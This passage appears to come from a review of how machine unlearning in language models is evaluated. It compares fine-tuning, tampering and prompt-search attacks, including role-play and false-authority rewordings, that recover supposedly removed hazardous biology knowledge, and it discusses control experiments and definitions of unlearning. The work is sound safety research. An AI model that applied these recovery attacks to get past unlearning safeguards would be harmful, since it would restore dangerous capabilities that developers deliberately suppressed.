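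Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that allows much more fine-tuning. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had only stopped the model from stating the facts, retraining on some of them should bring back the others.

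Deeb and Roger tried this with RMU and two other methods, on three sets of facts that the model had learned in its main training. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high as the original model after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because the scores include lucky guesses. If the original scored 60%, for example, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score 53%, which is only 79% as far above guessing. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that the model scored 25% on the material it was meant to keep, retraining still recovered much of what it was meant to forget.

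### Changing the weights to predict what prompts can do

A company that keeps its weights private may not care what fine-tuning can recover, since its users can only send prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that such a company should still run tampering attacks, such as fine-tuning, which change a model's weights or activations. The results help predict how well untried prompts would work. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology and saved versions at different stages of training, which gave them 65 models. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt search and six kinds of tampering.

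The table gives WMDP biology scores for six of the methods, using the best version of each. RR is the circuit-breaking method that the *Deep Ignorance* experiments also used. The last column rates the quality of the model's longer answers out of 10.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
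| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Only TAR resisted the attacks well, but its model could barely write fluent answers.

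On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute also tried prompt attacks it had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A developer could use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of the worst that prompts could do. The estimate can be far too cautious. For RR, prompts reached 28% and tampering 66%. The secret prompts also did better than fine-tuning on five models, so the estimate is not a guaranteed limit. All 65 models were made from one original model using eight methods, so they provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

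Milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, usually recovered less knowledge but helped show which models were more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of four other attacks to predict the worst result from a prompt attack. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could also choose tampering attacks. The improvement is modest, but tampering also took less computation than the best prompt searches.

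A later comparison suggests that developers who test only with prompts can miss knowledge that remains in a model. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, one unlearned with SimNPO and the other with RMU. Both scored close to 25% on the biology questions. Their strongest prompt attack raised the SimNPO version's score to 60%, but the RMU version's only to 28%. They describe RMU's result as robust erasure, which seems too generous because Che and colleagues raised a similar RMU model's score to 57% by tampering. The RMU version had also dropped from 100% to 26% on safe questions about neighbouring subjects, so its resistance may partly reflect general damage.

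### A near-perfect forgetting score

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained a model on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, the model could learn about them only from this training. The researchers then used SimNPO to unlearn two of them, and got a *forget quality* of 0.999 out of 1. They had another language model reword the 40 questions about those two authors in eight styles, such as role play and false claims of authority. A judge scored from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each reply revealed. Scores above 0.2 counted as successes, and 74.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

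The two results can be reconciled. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with a reference model trained only on the other authors. It tests whether the two models give different probabilities to right and wrong answers. The score is the p-value of that test, so 0.999 means only that the test found no difference. With 40 questions, the test detects a difference at the usual 5% level only if the two distributions are at least about 30 percentage points apart somewhere.

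The 74.7% is also a doubtful measure of what the model remembered. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten of the judge's verdicts from the four unlearning methods they attacked, and the person agreed with seven. One model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. They were a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the answer a score of 0.74. Some correct answers were easy to guess. One question asked for an author's gender, and another asked for the birthplace of an author with the surname Al-Kuwaiti, who was born in Kuwait City. However, a model unlearned with another method repeated, word for word, a long sentence about how an author's parents had shaped his style. It could hardly have guessed that, so some of the information had survived.

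### Attacks that may teach the answers

Diamant and colleagues hold that no attack could bring back knowledge that unlearning had really removed. Taken literally, this would make unlearning impossible, because anyone can put the answer in the prompt. They themselves dropped one attack because its prompts often contained clues or parts of the answers.

The prompts in *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) raise a similar question. A second language model is given the correct answer and writes up to 4,220 versions of each question. For multiple-choice questions, the search keeps the versions that most increase the probability of the correct letter. On 100 biology questions, this raised the success rate from 32% to 93% for a model that had learned to say it did not know, but only from 22% to 33% for a SimNPO model. Thousands of attempts aimed at a known letter will sometimes succeed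 by luck, and aiming the same search at a wrong letter could show how often. The low figure for SimNPO suggests that the search cannot force a model to give whichever letter is targeted, although a damaged model may simply respond less to changes in wording.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest criticism of these methods in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They took Phi-1.5, a small language model that predates TOFU, and fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on TOFU questions that were not in the training set. Phi-1.5 could not have remembered these authors, so the fine-tuning must have taught it something that helped, perhaps patterns in how the questions were written or just how to answer a multiple-choice question. A researcher who saw the same rise in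 an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge.

Feng and colleagues' argument about prompts is weaker. Łucki and colleagues had found, by search, a string of 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's score to nearly 55% when placed before any question. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can encode roughly 1,500 bits. The exam has just under 1,300 questions, and specifying one of four answers takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of them take about 1,430 bits. In principle, the string could therefore encode all the answers the model got right.

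But a string with room for the answers does not necessarily contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, and it had no access to the other answers. Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the whole exam and used seven questions to find a string that worked on it. The same string raised the score of a copy without this training from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that a string can inject knowledge, but the string could also have helped the copy use what it already knew. The copy had not been through unlearning, so a rise of 14 points after an attack does not by itself show that unlearning failed.

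An attack might also teach the model to choose the longest answer, a trick noted in *Deep Ignorance* that could raise a score from 25% to 46% without recovering any knowledge of biology. The trick alone would not explain the scores between 57% and 71% in the tampering experiments, but it could account for part of the rise.

### When the verdict depends on the format

The trick works only if the prompt shows all the options together. Feng and colleagues scored the same exam in two ways. In one, the prompt included the four options and the program took the letter with the highest probability. In the other, the prompt contained only the question and the program took the option whose full text had the highest average probability per token. Fine-tuning tended to restore the original score when the program used letters, but the recovery was much weaker when it used the text, particularly for models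 unlearned with NPO, a method that penalises the unwanted answers. The 100-token string produced a similar gap. With it, the model scored 53.9% with letters but 26.3% when the researchers checked the text it wrote.

An attack's success also depends on the data it uses. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model using exam questions and another using scientific papers, then fine-tuned each on both kinds of material. Recovery usually took fewer examples when the attack used the same kind of material as the unlearning. An attacker who doesn't know which kind the developer used may therefore recover less, and a tester who picks a different kind may wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

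In a third experiment, they searched for short additions to a prompt that would make a model give the right answer. When the model only had to prefer the correct letter to the other three, these additions were slightly harder to find after RMU or NPO than for the original model. When the model had to write the answer out, they were harder to find after RMU but easier after NPO. A developer could therefore have concluded that NPO made the right answer harder or easier to recover, depending on which test they used.

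Feng and colleagues propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and they suggest a fixed limit on how much attackers can add. *Downstream task awareness* means that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including writing free text, and report results for each format. Both are sensible, but they acknowledge that it is hard to measure how many bits a model gains from a biology paper. They also recommend treating verbatim memorisation as strong evidence. If an unlearned model can still produce a long passage from the forbidden material after a much shorter prompt, the passage must have been in the model.

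### The same attack on a model that never saw the material

Researchers can avoid estimating bits by running the attack on a second model that never learned the material. Whatever that model gains must come from the attack. If U, N and O are the scores after the attack for the unlearned, never-trained and original models, then

share of knowledge recovered = (U − N) ÷ (O − N)

Suppose an attack brings an unlearned model to 62% and the original to 65%. If it brings the never-trained model only to 30%, the share is 0.91, and the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge. If the never-trained model also reaches 62%, the share is zero, and the attack taught the model everything it seemed to recover. This comparison also gives q0, the probability in Kaur's measure that a search succeeds on a model without the property.

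Deeb and Roger ran this control with invented people and random birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the attack, compared with about 25% for guessing. For a positive control, they trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays until it was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, which lowered the score to 35%. The attack raised it back to 83%. Using 98% as a rough value for O, the share recovered is (83 − 31.2) ÷ (98 − 31.2), or about 78%. At least for birthdays, the attack added very little new knowledge and recovered most of the hidden knowledge.

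Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5 was in effect the same control, but there the attack did teach the model something. The results probably differ because a language model wrote TOFU's biographies, which gave them learnable patterns that random birthdays lack. A control on one set of facts is therefore weak evidence about another. Deeb and Roger got their 88% on historical dates and exam questions. They did not run a control on a model that had never been trained on those facts, though they had tried to choose facts that could not be inferred from one another.

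Gupta and colleagues could easily have run the control, because calculating forget quality requires a reference model that was not trained on the two authors, but they did not run their attacks on it. If they had, and the judge had scored it at 30%, for example, the share recovered would have been (74.7 − 30) ÷ (87.5 − 30), or 78%. At a score of 70%, it would have been 27%.

Invented facts make the control practical, because researchers can add them by fine-tuning instead of training a model from scratch. But unlearning may work differently on facts learned through fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger unlearned the birthdays with two of their three methods, the attack recovered less than 35% of the original score, which is close to guessing. With facts from the model's main training, it recovered at least 88%. Testing on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it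 is.

For hazardous biology, the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are the best available substitute for a never-trained model. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text gave them no useful knowledge. The same text restored knowledge in models with circuit breaking, so that knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The filtered models also resisted long fine-tuning on the sensitive papers, so the 16 steps used by Che and colleagues are unlikely to have taught their models most of the exam material. Recoveries after longer attacks, or after searches that used the correct answers, remain ambiguous without a control.

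A model may also infer a removed fact from others it still holds. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They count the fact as unlearned only if a capable questioner could not infer it from the model's other answers. A control model that was never trained on the fact but has the same general knowledge could make the same inference, so comparing the two would subtract it. Subtracting it is correct when judging whether the unlearning worked, but would be a mistake when judging whether the model is dangerous.

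### What "unlearned" should mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "machine unlearning" means. In their June 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues reserve the term for matching a model retrained without specified data, so that those data no longer have any influence. A retrained model might still answer a question about the deleted material because other documents contain the same fact, and an unlearned model could then answer it too and still meet the standard. The standard can also be stricter than testing whether a model has forgotten certain answers. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's solutions to mathematics problems without permission. If the model later refuses those problems but is still better at mathematics than a retrained model would be, the data still have an influence.

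Deeb and Roger ask whether the knowledge itself is gone. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights of a model that had truly lost the date should not have been predictably different. The weights after unlearning should therefore have zero mutual information with the date, meaning that nobody could learn anything about it from them. A model retrained without one document that gives the date would fail this test if it had learned the date from another document.

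Many developers want only to prevent harmful output. By that standard, a model that reliably refuses would pass even if it kept all its knowledge. A model that had never learned the material could still fail if it produced harmful output using papers supplied in the prompt. Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing harmful output is useful and often sufficient, but they would call it suppression or refusal. In their view, WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed, because nobody has defined exactly which training data the model should forget.

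Yoon and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that retraining a large model is usually too expensive. They reply that researchers can use a cheaper substitute and state what it is, or make a weaker claim. Others would keep "unlearning" as a general term and add a qualifier, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this if each qualifier comes with a definite guarantee and a matching test.

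They are right that the word alone doesn't tell a reader what a developer has shown. But removing the influence of particular data is a better aim for privacy and copyright than for weapons, because someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't care which document the model learned from. Yoon and colleagues' advice to compare recovery attempts with the results for a retrained model is useful for both purposes, since Deeb and Roger used the same control in their experiment with birthdays.
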